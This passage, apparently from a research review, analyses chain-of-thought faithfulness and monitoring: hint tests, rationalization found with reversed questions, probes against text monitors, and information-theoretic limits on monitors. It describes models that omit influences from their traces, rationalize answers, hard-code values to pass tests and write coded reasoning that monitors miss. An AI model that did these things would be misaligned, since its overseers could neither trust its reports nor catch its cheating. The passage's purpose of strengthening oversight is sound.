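In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava accept that models leave hints out of their traces, but argue that such a trace may still be an accurate account of part of the reasoning. A model computes its answer through many processes running in parallel, while a trace is a single line of sentences, so the trace has to leave out a great deal, which may include the hint. They call this omission "incompleteness" and reserve "unfaithfulness" for a trace that does not match the model's reasoning.

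Zaman and Srivastava also argue that the hint test fixes in advance which factor a trace has to name and does not check whether the rest of the text is accurate. A trace that mentions the hint can pass even if the hint did not drive the decision. Training models to pass the test might also produce models that recite cues instead of reporting what influenced their answers. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that leaving out the hint does not prove a trace unfaithful, and they do not claim that all traces are faithful.

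This seems right as a point about the word "unfaithful", since a report can be true and partial. It is less convincing as a defence of leaving out the hint, because a hint test counts only cases in which the answer changed when the hint appeared. An overseer needs to know what changed the answer more than anything else a short account could leave out. Lack of space is also a doubtful explanation, because in the study by Chen and colleagues the traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

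To support the objection, Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result. They tested three small models that were not trained for long reasoning (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on three sets of questions, with a professor's opinion, metadata or black squares as the hint. In every combination, the test labeled about 80% or more of the traces for switched answers unfaithful, and nearly all of them when the hint was metadata or black squares.

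Their automated judge was weak, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31% on 100 hand-labelled cases. Those figures would fit a sample in which humans found 16 disclosures and the judge found five of them, but also wrongly counted nine other traces as disclosures. The missed disclosures and false positives almost cancel in the total, so the 80% figure is probably sound even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

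They then applied two other metrics to the traces that had failed. A trace passes the first, the filler test, if the answer changes without the trace. In many settings more than 20% of the failed traces passed, with a high of about 60% for Llama-3.2-3B and black squares. For the second metric, they trained the model to forget one step of its reasoning, then asked for the answer without a trace. The trace counts as faithful if forgetting any single step changes the answer. In every setting, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces that could be tested this way passed. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, none of the 83 traces tested on one question set passed.

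However, these metrics are close to the causal criterion, so passing them does not show that a trace disclosed enough. In some settings, few of the failed traces passed them anyway. For Llama-3.3-70B with metadata hints, only 1 of 659 passed the filler test. Most of those traces neither mentioned the hint nor, by this measure, contributed to the answer.

There are also reasons not to let causal metrics overrule the hint test. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared a standard metric, which removes steps from a trace, with human judgments of faithfulness. The two were negatively correlated, including on traces whose answers depended on a hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar reversal between two models. Qwen3-8B acknowledged 89.4% of the hints that changed its answer, more than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did, yet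 removing the trace shifted Qwen's answers less. The paper takes this as evidence that the metric ranks the models in the wrong order. But Qwen may equally have disclosed hints more often in text its answers did not depend on, as in trace B.

### Sampling more than one trace

If a trace omits the hint because it is a compressed account, another attempt at the same question might include it. Zaman and Srivastava test this with a measure they call faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. They sample 128 traces per question and keep the n traces that end in the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, then

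faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen traces omit the hint. They average the result over questions.

Suppose 8 traces switched to the hinted answer and 2 of them mention the hint. With k = 1, the chance of picking a trace that mentions it is 2/8, or 25%. With k = 4, there are 70 possible sets of four traces, and in 15 of them no trace mentions the hint. The chance of at least one mention is therefore 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

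For the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For the metadata and black-squares hints, extra samples hardly helped. Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved on all three hints, with the largest gain on the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness on the professor hint is incompleteness.

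The measure can't support that conclusion, because it necessarily rises with k whenever some traces mention the hint, whatever the reason the others don't. In the single-trace test, Gemma-3-4B credited the professor in about 18% of switches. If it did so at random, at that rate on every question, at least one of 16 traces would mention the professor 96% of the time. A rate close to 0.9 is no higher than we would expect from a model that occasionally discloses the hint.

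Zaman and Srivastava reply that random disclosure should produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But random disclosure would also produce an almost flat curve for a hint that traces almost never mention. If 0.2% of traces mention a hint, a set of sixteen would contain a mention about 3% of the time. The weak judge is another reason for doubt, because wrongly crediting one of the k traces is enough for the whole set to count as faithful. The judge wrongly credited 11% of the hand-labelled traces that did not disclose. If that rate held for the professor hint and the errors were independent, the errors alone would push faithful@16 to about 85%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the other two metrics on traces that contained no hint words and got similar results, but this check does not cover faithful@k.

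The sampling result is still useful in practice because, for some models and hints, an overseer who reruns the same prompt has a good chance of seeing the influence mentioned. For metadata and black squares in the small models, the overseer would almost never see it mentioned.

### How a trace can carry a hint without naming it

The objection has better support in another experiment. A hint can change the answer directly, or it can change what the model writes, which then changes the answer. Causal mediation analysis separates these routes by mixing prompts and traces. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given the original prompt x and the original trace c. Let x′ be the prompt with the hint, and c′ a trace that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that does not name it. Then

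direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

The direct effect is the change in the model's answer when the hint is added to the prompt but the model keeps the reasoning it wrote without it. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the model keeps the reasoning it wrote with it. Suppose the chance of the hinted answer starts at 10%, rises to 40% when only the prompt changes, and rises to 55% when only the reasoning changes. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 45. The two need not add up to the total effect, because the prompt and the reasoning can interact.

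With the professor hint, the indirect effect, which acts through the trace, was positive for all three small models on all three question sets. It was larger than the direct effect on two sets for Llama-3-8B and smaller on two for Gemma-3-4B. The metadata hint mostly affected answers directly, while the black-squares hint mostly acted through the trace. Qwen3-32B was an exception, since its traces made the hinted answer less likely under the metadata hint.

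In one printed example of such a trace, a model is asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. It first reasons that the path must be complete and answers "closed". After a metadata hint, it writes that the path must be "unobstructed" and answers "open". The hint doesn't appear in the reasoning, but it seems to have changed the model's choice of word, and that word leads to the wrong answer.

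So the analysis establishes that a trace can fail the disclosure criterion by never naming a hint and still meet the causal one by influencing the answer. The experiment is weaker evidence about what happened in the original run, because the hint was still in the prompt there and might have been enough without the new reasoning. The printed traces also end by stating an answer, and if that sentence stayed in the inserted text, part of the indirect effect is just the model copying it. Finally, an argument can move a model towards an answer whether it was the model's real reason or only a pretext.

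### One trace and one decision

A deployed monitor usually gets a single trace, because the action follows the first attempt. If 2 in 8 traces name the influence, a monitor that looks for it by name will miss three out of four such cases, even if every omission is innocent. The incompleteness objection therefore answers the charge of misrepresentation, but it doesn't help the monitor detect the influence.

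How much this matters depends on what other information the monitor has. In the study by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified whether the expert's opinion had changed the model's answer in all 22 test cases. But the monitor had the correct answers, which an overseer of real work seldom has, and a rule that used only the model's final answer did equally well.

Gema and colleagues provide more direct evidence that monitors miss a cue's influence when the trace omits it. They define unverbalized adoption as the share of cued cases in which the answer follows the user's preference and the trace states no decision to do so. If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of their traces state that decision, the share is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30%. They then had two monitors look for adopted preferences in answers from the largest model in each of the eight families. Detection was worse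 where unverbalized adoption was higher, with a correlation of −0.54 for the stronger monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, and −0.78 for GPT-4o-mini. Adding the trace detectably improved the stronger monitor's detection only when the cue was in the user's message. The 32 data points come from eight models, so the exact correlations deserve little weight, but the correlation is negative for both monitors.

Two results suggest that overseers can't rely on getting models to disclose an influence by asking, as they might if models left influences out only to be brief. Gema and colleagues tried a system prompt that told models to attribute relevant information to its source. It narrowed the disclosure gap between user messages and tool outputs in seven of the 15 models, but in some of these mainly because disclosure got worse for user messages. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed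 the gap by at most 7 percentage points in any model. Neither result refutes the incompleteness account, since a model may be unable to report an influence it has not represented in words.

Trace C fits the incompleteness account well. An investigator could run a version of the hint test on it by replacing the April test with one for June. If the model then writes a special case for June, the tests determined which periods the code handles, and the trace omits this because it only works out weekdays and holidays. The arithmetic is correct and is how the model arrived at 20 and 9, but it doesn't explain why the model computed only those two numbers.

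Published rates don't help much in predicting how often such an agent would mention the tests. The closest cue in Young's study is the grading key, which the models acknowledged in 77.7% of switches. But Young reports that in a study by Chen and colleagues, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of their traces. A developer would have to measure the rate for its own agent and its own kind of cheating.

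Rerunning the agent could help if some of its traces mention the tests and the overseer holds back the code until the other traces are available. If the monitor has only trace C, it has to infer the cheat from the planned branches.

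## When the reasoning gives false grounds for the answer

Traces C and D both fail the disclosure criterion, but a reader of trace C could notice only an omission. In trace D, something suspicious is in plain view, and the model gives the reader a reason to accept it by arguing that the two tested periods are the billing periods the specification means. This is rationalization in the everyday sense. Researchers also call it motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards an answer the model favours on other grounds.

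It is harder to show that a trace gives false grounds for an answer than to show that it leaves something out. An experimenter who plants a hint can search the trace for a mention of it, but an argument that could have led to the answer reads the same whether or not it did. One solution is to ask a second question where the same argument would require the opposite answer.

### Reversed questions

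Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". Their main example uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and two places, the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model compared latitudes and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 runs, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that something other than the stated reasons decided at least one of the answers. We can't tell from the pair alone which trace is the rationalization.

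The full set has 4,834 pairs, covering properties such as film release dates and the locations of cities. A pair counts as unfaithful if it meets three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions must differ by at least 50 percentage points. Across all questions of that type, the model must lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. And the model must do worse on the question whose correct answer goes against that lean.

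GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, such as 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from 1.84% without extended thinking to 0.04% (two pairs) with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, but rose to 0.25% with a budget of 64,000 tokens. With the larger budget, the model invented reasons for answering yes or no to some questions that it had declined to answer with the smaller budget because it lacked information.

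The lowest of these rates are weak evidence. In a hand check, about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, which would be nearly 100 pairs in the full set. DeepSeek-R1's rate amounts to 18 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to seven, so ambiguity could account for all of these, but not for the roughly 650 from GPT-4o-mini.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another, more innocent explanation. The wording of a question might affect which facts the model recalls, and the model might then reason honestly from those facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, said in 25 of 25 runs that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 of 25 that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. It always dated *Taal* to 1999 and changed the other film's date to fit its answer. But it didn't know when *Puratchikkaaran* came out, and when asked directly it gave years from 1987 to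 2013.

Recall can't explain the pairs in which the model used the same facts both times and changed only the argument. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, these made up a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs. But for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, every unfaithful pair involved changed facts. The evidence for motivated reasoning is therefore good for the weaker models in the study, but the question is still open for the reasoning models.

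The researchers also looked for the lean toward yes or no inside Llama 3.3 70B before it began to reason. Their best probe predicted how often the model would say yes to a type of question, and it explained about two thirds of the variation in that rate on properties it had not been trained on. So the lean is partly present before the first word of the trace, but this doesn't prove that it caused the answers.

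An overseer who can query the model again can use the same method without knowing the right answer. The overseer could swap the tests, as with trace C. If the model then argued that the new periods were "the two billing periods", this would expose trace D, because the specification would not have changed.

Some false grounds are visible in a single trace. Arcuschin and colleagues also gave models problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem was to find every n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one combination for n = 2, found that it failed, and then cited a "careful examination of the constraints" to rule out every n ≥ 2. The final answer was right, but the trace contains no such examination. In a separate chat, the same model judged the step invalid, so a monitor that checks each step has a fair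 chance of catching false grounds of this kind.

### Monitors and probes on hinted questions

A monitor that sees only one trace has to judge the argument from that trace alone. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) compared such a monitor with probes on hinted multiple-choice questions. They used three small models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and pointed the hint at each option in turn.

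The detector had to distinguish "motivated" answers, which the hint had changed, from "aligned" ones, which the model would have given anyway. It did not have the answers the model gave when there was no hint.

The monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It received the prompt, a description of the hint, the whole trace and the answer, and scored how likely the hint was to have changed the answer. The researchers trained their probes on activations taken just before the trace or at its end. For two of the three kinds of hint, they dropped traces that contained words such as "expert" or "metadata", so that the remaining traces did not openly mention the hint.

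| Detector | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano monitor | Prompt, full trace and answer | The standard of comparison |
| Probe before the trace | Activations after reading the prompt | About as good as the monitor |
| Probe after the trace | Activations at the end of the trace | Better than the monitor in all three models, by a smaller margin for Llama |

On a harder task, the early probe had to pick out cases where the model would later give a motivated answer from all other cases, including those where it would resist the hint. The probe's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, which is well above chance, but the probe would still make many errors.

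Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a probe to identify the hinted option from the model's activations. On one set of questions, with an expert's opinion as the hint, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of Qwen's traces, close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% near the end. These traces never mentioned the hint. But the probe could also identify the option when the model resisted the hint, so the option's presence in the activations doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

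The comparison favoured the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same task, while the monitor was a small model working from instructions alone. Excluding the traces that mentioned the hint also removed the cases where a text monitor has the most evidence. The result therefore applies to traces that fail the disclosure criterion, and it doesn't show that probes outperform text monitors in general.

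Some of a probe's score may also come from the difficulty of the question. In a similar experiment by Angdembay and colleagues, probes given only the question scored 0.65 for Llama and 0.66 for Qwen, while probes on the finished trace scored 0.75 and 0.84.

### Can an argument persuade the monitor?

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested whether a detector could predict from a model's reasoning trace whether its final response would refuse a harmful request or comply with it. The requests came from three standard test sets, and the models were open reasoning models whose fine-tuning had weakened their safety training. The prediction is difficult because a model may write in its trace that a request is illegal and that it shouldn't answer, and then answer anyway.

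The table gives F1 scores for one model, s1.1-7B. F1 combines the share of a detector's "safe" verdicts that are right with the share of safe responses it labels "safe". A perfect score is 100.

| Detector | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| Text classifier trained on the task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the trace | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
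| Harmfulness classifier on the full trace | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

On a smaller test of 60 cases, a probe trained on 100 labelled examples did better than GPT-4.1, which had the same examples in its prompt, and better than seven graduate students. The students who had studied the examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they learned to rely on surface cues such as the length of the trace. The probe's lead on this test can't come only from having labelled examples, since GPT-4.1 and some of the students had them too.

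The probe's lead is less consistent than the F1 scores suggest. F1 depends on the detector's cut-off between safe and unsafe. The area under the precision-recall curve covers all cut-offs, and on that measure the best harmfulness classifier beat the probe for one DeepSeek-R1 derivative, 61.1 to 54.2, and roughly matched it for another. The study also covers only refusals, and predicting the response would be unnecessary if the monitor could read it.

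Trace D differs somewhat from this kind of misleading deliberation because it contains an innocent explanation of the evidence that should raise suspicion. A model that hesitates in its trace and then gives way may never argue for what it does. The UK AI Security Institute's simulation is closer to trace D, because a monitor missed more violations when it read the full trace as well as the actions. A persuasive argument could explain that, but so could the amount of extra text.

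An experimenter could separate the two by showing a monitor the same code with trace D, with an equally long version of trace E, and with no trace. If the monitor cleared the code more often with D than with E, the argument would be responsible. Checking the claim against the task gives a monitor some protection that checking only whether the reasoning sounds sensible does not, because a specification for counting working days in any billing period doesn't single out April and early May.

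### Why metrics fail on wrong answers

False grounds are most harmful when the answer they support is wrong, which is also when automatic detection is weakest. Angdembay and colleagues examined FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Of the 340 unfaithful traces, 233 (69%) ended in a wrong answer. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong would give an AUC of about 0.70, higher than any automatic metric they tested. A metric can therefore look useful on the whole collection just because it tends to pick out wrong answers.

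To remove this effect, they evaluated the metrics separately on right and wrong answers. On right answers, some of the metrics separated faithful traces from rationalizations moderately well, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, although two of them did so only when their scores were reversed. On wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than chance. They also prompted GPT-4o-mini to judge the traces without giving it the correct answers. It outperformed the metrics on both groups, with 0.83 on right answers and 0.68 on wrong ones.

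The step-removal metric measures how much the probability of the answer changes, on average, when one step of the trace is removed. If a model has solved the problem, it can often work out the answer again without that step, so its score is low. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a rationalized answer depends more on the text of the trace, so the model can't recover it as easily. Among correct answers, faithful traces averaged 0.23 and rationalizations averaged 0.41. The metric does separate the two groups, but in the wrong direction, since it was designed to score faithful traces higher.

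Among wrong answers, honest errors averaged 0.37 and unfaithful ones 0.40. The averages are probably close because a model with a wrong answer has no sound solution to rely on instead of the written reasoning. Its answer therefore depends on that reasoning in both cases, whether it contains an honest mistake or is an excuse.

The 69% figure may partly reflect how people labelled the traces, since they could probably see which answers were wrong. The metrics' failure on wrong answers also comes from a single benchmark, and the uncertainty is wide enough to allow for a modest effect. Even so, there is no evidence that an overseer could use these metrics to tell honest errors from rationalized ones.

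### What a probe's advantage shows

When a probe outperforms a reader, the model contains information about the target property that the reader didn't extract. A better monitor could help if the text contains that information and the reader overlooked it or believed the argument, but not if the text lacks the information.

Training a text classifier on the same labels as the probe helps to tell these apart. In the hint experiment by Angdembay and colleagues, such a classifier scored 0.61 for Llama and 0.75 for Qwen, about 0.14 and 0.08 below the probes. This suggests that the text lacks some of the information that the probes use, but the classifier was built on an older and fairly weak language model, and a stronger one might close the gap. On Llama's wrong answers, the scores of the probe and the prompted judge were almost uncorrelated, and combining them worked slightly better than using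 the judge alone, so the two seem to pick up different evidence.

A probe trained on one kind of rationalization may well fail to detect another. Angdembay and colleagues found no evidence that probes trained on right answers worked on wrong ones, or vice versa. They also told seven models to justify a given answer. Probes recognized these staged rationalizations in every model, but in the two models used to test transfer, they did no better than chance on average at detecting traces that people had labelled unfaithful. Training on hint-induced rationalizations worked better, though the benefit depended on the model and the source of the questions. Staged rationalizations are the easiest to produce and detect, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a probe will detect unstaged ones.

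Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied naturally occurring model behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. They also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from transcripts whether specific edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that describe a model's activations did not improve Claude's predictions.

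The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, one tool's output stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. This suggests that access to activations is of limited use without labelled examples of the behaviour. The result doesn't contradict the hint experiments, because it comes from general-purpose tools, not probes trained for the task.

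For trace D, a developer would need examples of agents that hard-coded values to pass the tests, and of agents that hard-coded them because they misread a specification. Both kinds of trace might contain the same argument. The developer would have to label each example by rerunning the task with different tests, and for any single piece of code, that rerun would already show why the agent hard-coded the values.

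## When the text holds the information a monitor needs

A monitor can miss something because the trace lacks the evidence or because the monitor fails to use evidence that is there. Anwar and colleagues separate these two cases using information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another.

### The ideal monitor

The framework has four variables. X is the prompt, Z is the trace, O is the output (the final answer or action) and Y is the target property, such as whether the code only handles the visible tests. The model writes Z after reading X, and produces O after reading both. Y depends only on X and O, so a perfect judge of code could determine Y from the task and the submitted function.

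The framework compares two ideal monitors, neither of which sees the output. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the prompt and the trace. Both know the model perfectly, so they know how likely each output is given what they have read, and they can judge any output correctly. Each then guesses the likelier value of Y. The value of the trace is the gain in accuracy:

δ = accuracy with prompt and trace − accuracy with prompt alone.

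How large δ can be depends on the conditional mutual information I(Y;Z|X). This is the average amount by which the trace reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. It is zero if the presence of the property makes no difference to what the trace is likely to contain. If the trace always settles the question, it equals all the uncertainty that the prompt left. The unit here is the nat, and a fair coin toss has about 0.69 nats of uncertainty. Anwar and colleagues prove that

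0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z|X)).

The lower limit holds because an ideal monitor can ignore a useless trace. For the upper limit, the proof compares the monitor's probabilities for Y before and after it reads the trace. Accuracy can't rise by more than those probabilities move, and Pinsker's inequality limits how far they can move for a given amount of information.

### An agent that cheats in one run out of five

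Suppose an agent attempts the billing task many times and cheats in 20% of runs. Its trace mentions special-casing the tests in 80% of the cheating runs. The mention also turns up in 5% of the honest runs, for instance when the agent considers the shortcut and rejects it. Over 1,000 runs, the counts are:

| | Trace mentions it | Trace does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | 160 | 40 | 200 |
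| Honest runs | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Without the trace, a monitor does best by guessing "honest" every time, which is right in 80% of runs. A monitor that relies on the mention is right in 160 + 760 = 920 of 1,000 runs, or 92%, so δ is 0.12.

Before reading the trace, the monitor has about 0.50 nats of uncertainty about whether the agent cheated. Knowing whether the mention is there reduces this to 0.26 on average, so the mutual information is about 0.24 nats and the upper bound on δ is √0.48, or about 0.69. This bound is very loose, since a monitor that is already right 80% of the time can't gain more than 0.20. It is loose partly because the proof lets one probability rise by the sum of all the changes, although every rise needs an equal fall elsewhere. Counting only the rises halves the bound to 0.35, which is still above the possible gain of 0.20. The bound is mainly useful when the trace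 contains no information about Y, because it then implies that no monitor gains accuracy from reading it.

A second result in the paper is more informative for this agent. It uses Fano's inequality to calculate the minimum information required for a given accuracy. For 92% accuracy, the trace must supply at least 0.22 nats, and the mention supplies 0.24. For 99%, the trace would have to supply 0.44 of the available 0.50 nats, so a monitor can reach very high accuracy only if the text nearly settles the question in almost every run.

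This calculation doesn't depend on whether the mention caused the cheat. Writing that sentence may have led the agent to special-case the tests, or its first few words may have already committed it to the cheat, which it then reported. The counts, δ and the mutual information would be the same in both cases.

A trace can still be useful when δ is zero, especially if misconduct is rare. If the agent cheated in only 2% of runs, with the other two rates unchanged, 1,000 runs would contain 16 cheats with a mention and 49 honest runs with one. A mention would be more likely to come from an honest run, so a monitor that maximized accuracy would call every run honest, and δ would be zero. Yet an overseer who reviewed the 65 runs with a mention would find 16 of the 20 cheats. Accuracy gives a missed cheat and a false alarm equal weight, which few overseers would do.

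### Information about the output

A trace can reveal a good deal about the output and nothing about the target property. Anwar and colleagues express this as a sum:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

The left side is all the information the trace gives about the output. The first term on the right is the information it gives about the target property, and the last is the information it gives about the rest of the output. If the left side is zero, both terms on the right are zero, and so is δ. The trace therefore can't improve accuracy unless it gives information about the output. That information isn't sufficient, because it may all be in the last term. For example, a reader can predict from Trace E that the submitted code will have tidier variable names, but this doesn't help find the cheat.

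Anwar and colleagues expect traces to reveal features of a plan more readily than low-level details. In the paper's example, a trace perfectly describes a correct recursive algorithm, but whether the program crashes may still depend on how the code passes a large matrix from one call to the next, which the model decides only when it writes the code. Special-casing the tests is a feature of the plan, while a one-character bug that the model planted on purpose might be either, depending on whether the model planned it in words.

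Emmons and colleagues found that traces are easier to monitor when the model needs them to do the task. The framework supports this only in part. If the model needs the trace, the trace contains information about the output, so the necessary condition holds. But Anwar and colleagues note that the condition can also hold when the trace is an after-the-fact explanation or contains excerpts of the output. A trace that is a rationalization by the causal criterion can therefore be as informative as one the model used to produce the output.

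Their diagram includes an arrow from the trace to the output, but the proofs don't rely on it, so the results don't require the trace to meet the causal criterion. The bound on δ uses only the probabilities of X, Z and Y, and the sum above assumes only that Y depends on nothing beyond the prompt and the output. In an appendix, the researchers add internal activations that affect the output alongside the written trace, and the main results still hold.

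If the cheat in trace B really was fixed before the model wrote its first word, then strictly speaking δ is zero for that trace, even though the trace spells out the cheat. Until the first word, the model's activations depend only on the prompt, and chance enters when the model starts choosing words. A cheat fixed by then would therefore occur every time the model received this prompt. The ideal prompt-only monitor has complete information about the model, so it would predict the cheat from the prompt alone.

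The baseline for this result is a reader that no overseer has. The appendix also discusses "usable information", a measure by Xu and colleagues that suits real monitors better. It is how much the trace improves the predictions of the best monitor of some limited kind, such as a language model with a prompt. By this measure, trace B could be very informative, since such a monitor can't tell from the task alone that this model will cheat.

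### Misreading the trace and misjudging the output

The framework treats a real monitor as doing two things, predicting the output from the trace and then judging that output. It can go wrong at either. The information gap is the difference between the outputs that the monitor expects after reading the trace and those that the model actually tends to produce. Elicitation error is the difference between the monitor's judgment of an output and the correct one. Anwar and colleagues measure both with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. They prove that

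shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2·(information gap + elicitation error)),

where the shortfall is relative to the ideal monitor that reads the same trace.

With trace C, a monitor might interpret "Add a branch for each" as meaning that a general calculation for all other periods will follow, and so predict honest code. This is an information gap. With trace D, a monitor might correctly predict a table of two fixed values but accept the argument that the specification requires one, which is elicitation error. Neither term describes the failure on trace E, because the ideal monitor would do no better with that text.

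Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, which have little ability to hide reasoning in coded text. They count a monitor's failure to see through misleading rationalizations as elicitation error. If a model did reason in coded text, the information gap could become the larger problem, and the model itself might be the best monitor because it can predict its own outputs from its own traces. An overseer who suspected the model of misconduct would then have to rely on that same model's judgment. The paper cites an experiment by Stickland and Korbak in which a model trained to write coded traces was its own best monitor.

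The split is easier to define than to measure, because a monitor usually gives a verdict without stating what output it predicted. An experimenter could first ask the monitor to predict the code, then show it the real code and ask for a verdict. A monitor that predicted the two fixed values and still approved of them would have misjudged the output.

### Why read the trace when the code is available

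If Y depends only on the prompt and the output code, an ideal monitor that reads the code does at least as well as one that reads the trace. Its advantage is at most √(2·I(Y;O|X,Z)), where the mutual information measures how much the code reveals about Y once the prompt and trace are known. The framework might therefore seem to imply that an overseer who has the code doesn't need the trace.

Real monitors have limited skill, however, and can find the same fact more easily in one text than in another. A monitor can read in one sentence of Trace A that the function will return 20 and 9 for the tested periods, but it might have trouble noticing those two constants in a change of two thousand lines. The trace then contains more usable information than the code, although it contains less in the strict sense. *Learning to Be Monitored* cites evidence from Baker and colleagues that monitors detected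 reward hacking in coding tasks better with access to the trace than with actions and outputs alone.

In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, by contrast, the monitor had more misses when it read the trace as well as the actions. An ideal monitor never loses accuracy by reading more. If this monitor became less accurate overall, it judged the evidence badly, because it could still read the actions. The increase in misses alone doesn't show that overall accuracy fell, because false alarms may also have fallen.

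### Tests of what a monitor can detect

The ideal monitors need probabilities that nobody knows, so researchers test real monitors on real traces. Guan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, built a set of these tests for *Monitoring Monitorability*, and several other groups have since used them. Guan and colleagues define monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's ..." (quoted in Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, 2026).

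*Learning to Be Monitored* describes the three types of tests. The examples in the table are mostly from *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which used six of the tests with a monitor that saw the trace and the task but not the final answer.

| Type | What the monitor looks for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Evidence that something added to the prompt or environment influenced the model | A hinted answer to a science question; an incentive to answer questions on hazardous knowledge wrongly |
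| Process | Evidence of a valid route to a correct answer | The theorems that the model applied |
| Outcome property | A property that a separate grader has labelled from the output or actions | Cheating on an impossible coding task; claiming to have finished a task when necessary information was missing |

The billing agent would belong in the last row, since the submitted code shows whether it handles only the tested periods.

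Guan and colleagues score monitors with the g-mean, the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags) and specificity (the share of honest runs that it clears). The blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains that they prefer this to F1 because it separates monitorability from how often the model misbehaves. In the billing agent example, a monitor that flags every mention has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so the squared g-mean, their product, is 0.76. If the rate of cheating falls from 20% to 2%, the product doesn't change, but F1 for detecting cheats falls from 0.80 to 0.38, even though the monitor reads the traces just as well.

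That stability makes it easier to compare models that misbehave at different rates, but it also hides the share of alarms that are false, which an overseer needs to know. The squared g-mean is 0.76 at both a 20% and a 2% rate of cheating, but one alarm in five is false at 20% and three in four are false at 2%.

Emmons and colleagues grade the text directly in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). When the model has solved a task correctly, they score its trace from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer). The two scores can differ widely. On Anwar and colleagues' coding tasks, a model trained only to pass the visible tests scored 4.0 for legibility and 0.8 for coverage. But neither score is tied to a target property. Trace C is easy to follow and includes every sum behind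 20 and 9, so it could score well on both even if a monitor missed the cheat.

### When nobody knows which answers the hint caused

In an intervention test, unlike an outcome test, no grader can tell from a single answer whether the hint caused it. In one case from *Learning to Be Monitored*, a model has to choose the main selling point of a VPN app. The app's marketing calls it privacy-friendly, but it collects user data. The experimenters add pressure by saying that the model's promotion may suffer if it doesn't advertise privacy. In its trace, Qwen3.5-9B refuses to put downloads ahead of honesty, and then advertises privacy anyway. Over four readings each, two monitors never found that the pressure had influenced the answer, and a third found it once. The monitors may have been wrong, but the model might also have advertised privacy without the pressure.

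Guan and colleagues deal with this by sampling many answers with and without the intervention. Let p₁ be the rate of the target answer with it and p₀ the rate without it. Then at least the fraction

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the target answers given under the intervention would not have occurred without it. They divide the monitor's observed detection rate on those answers by R and cap the result at 1.

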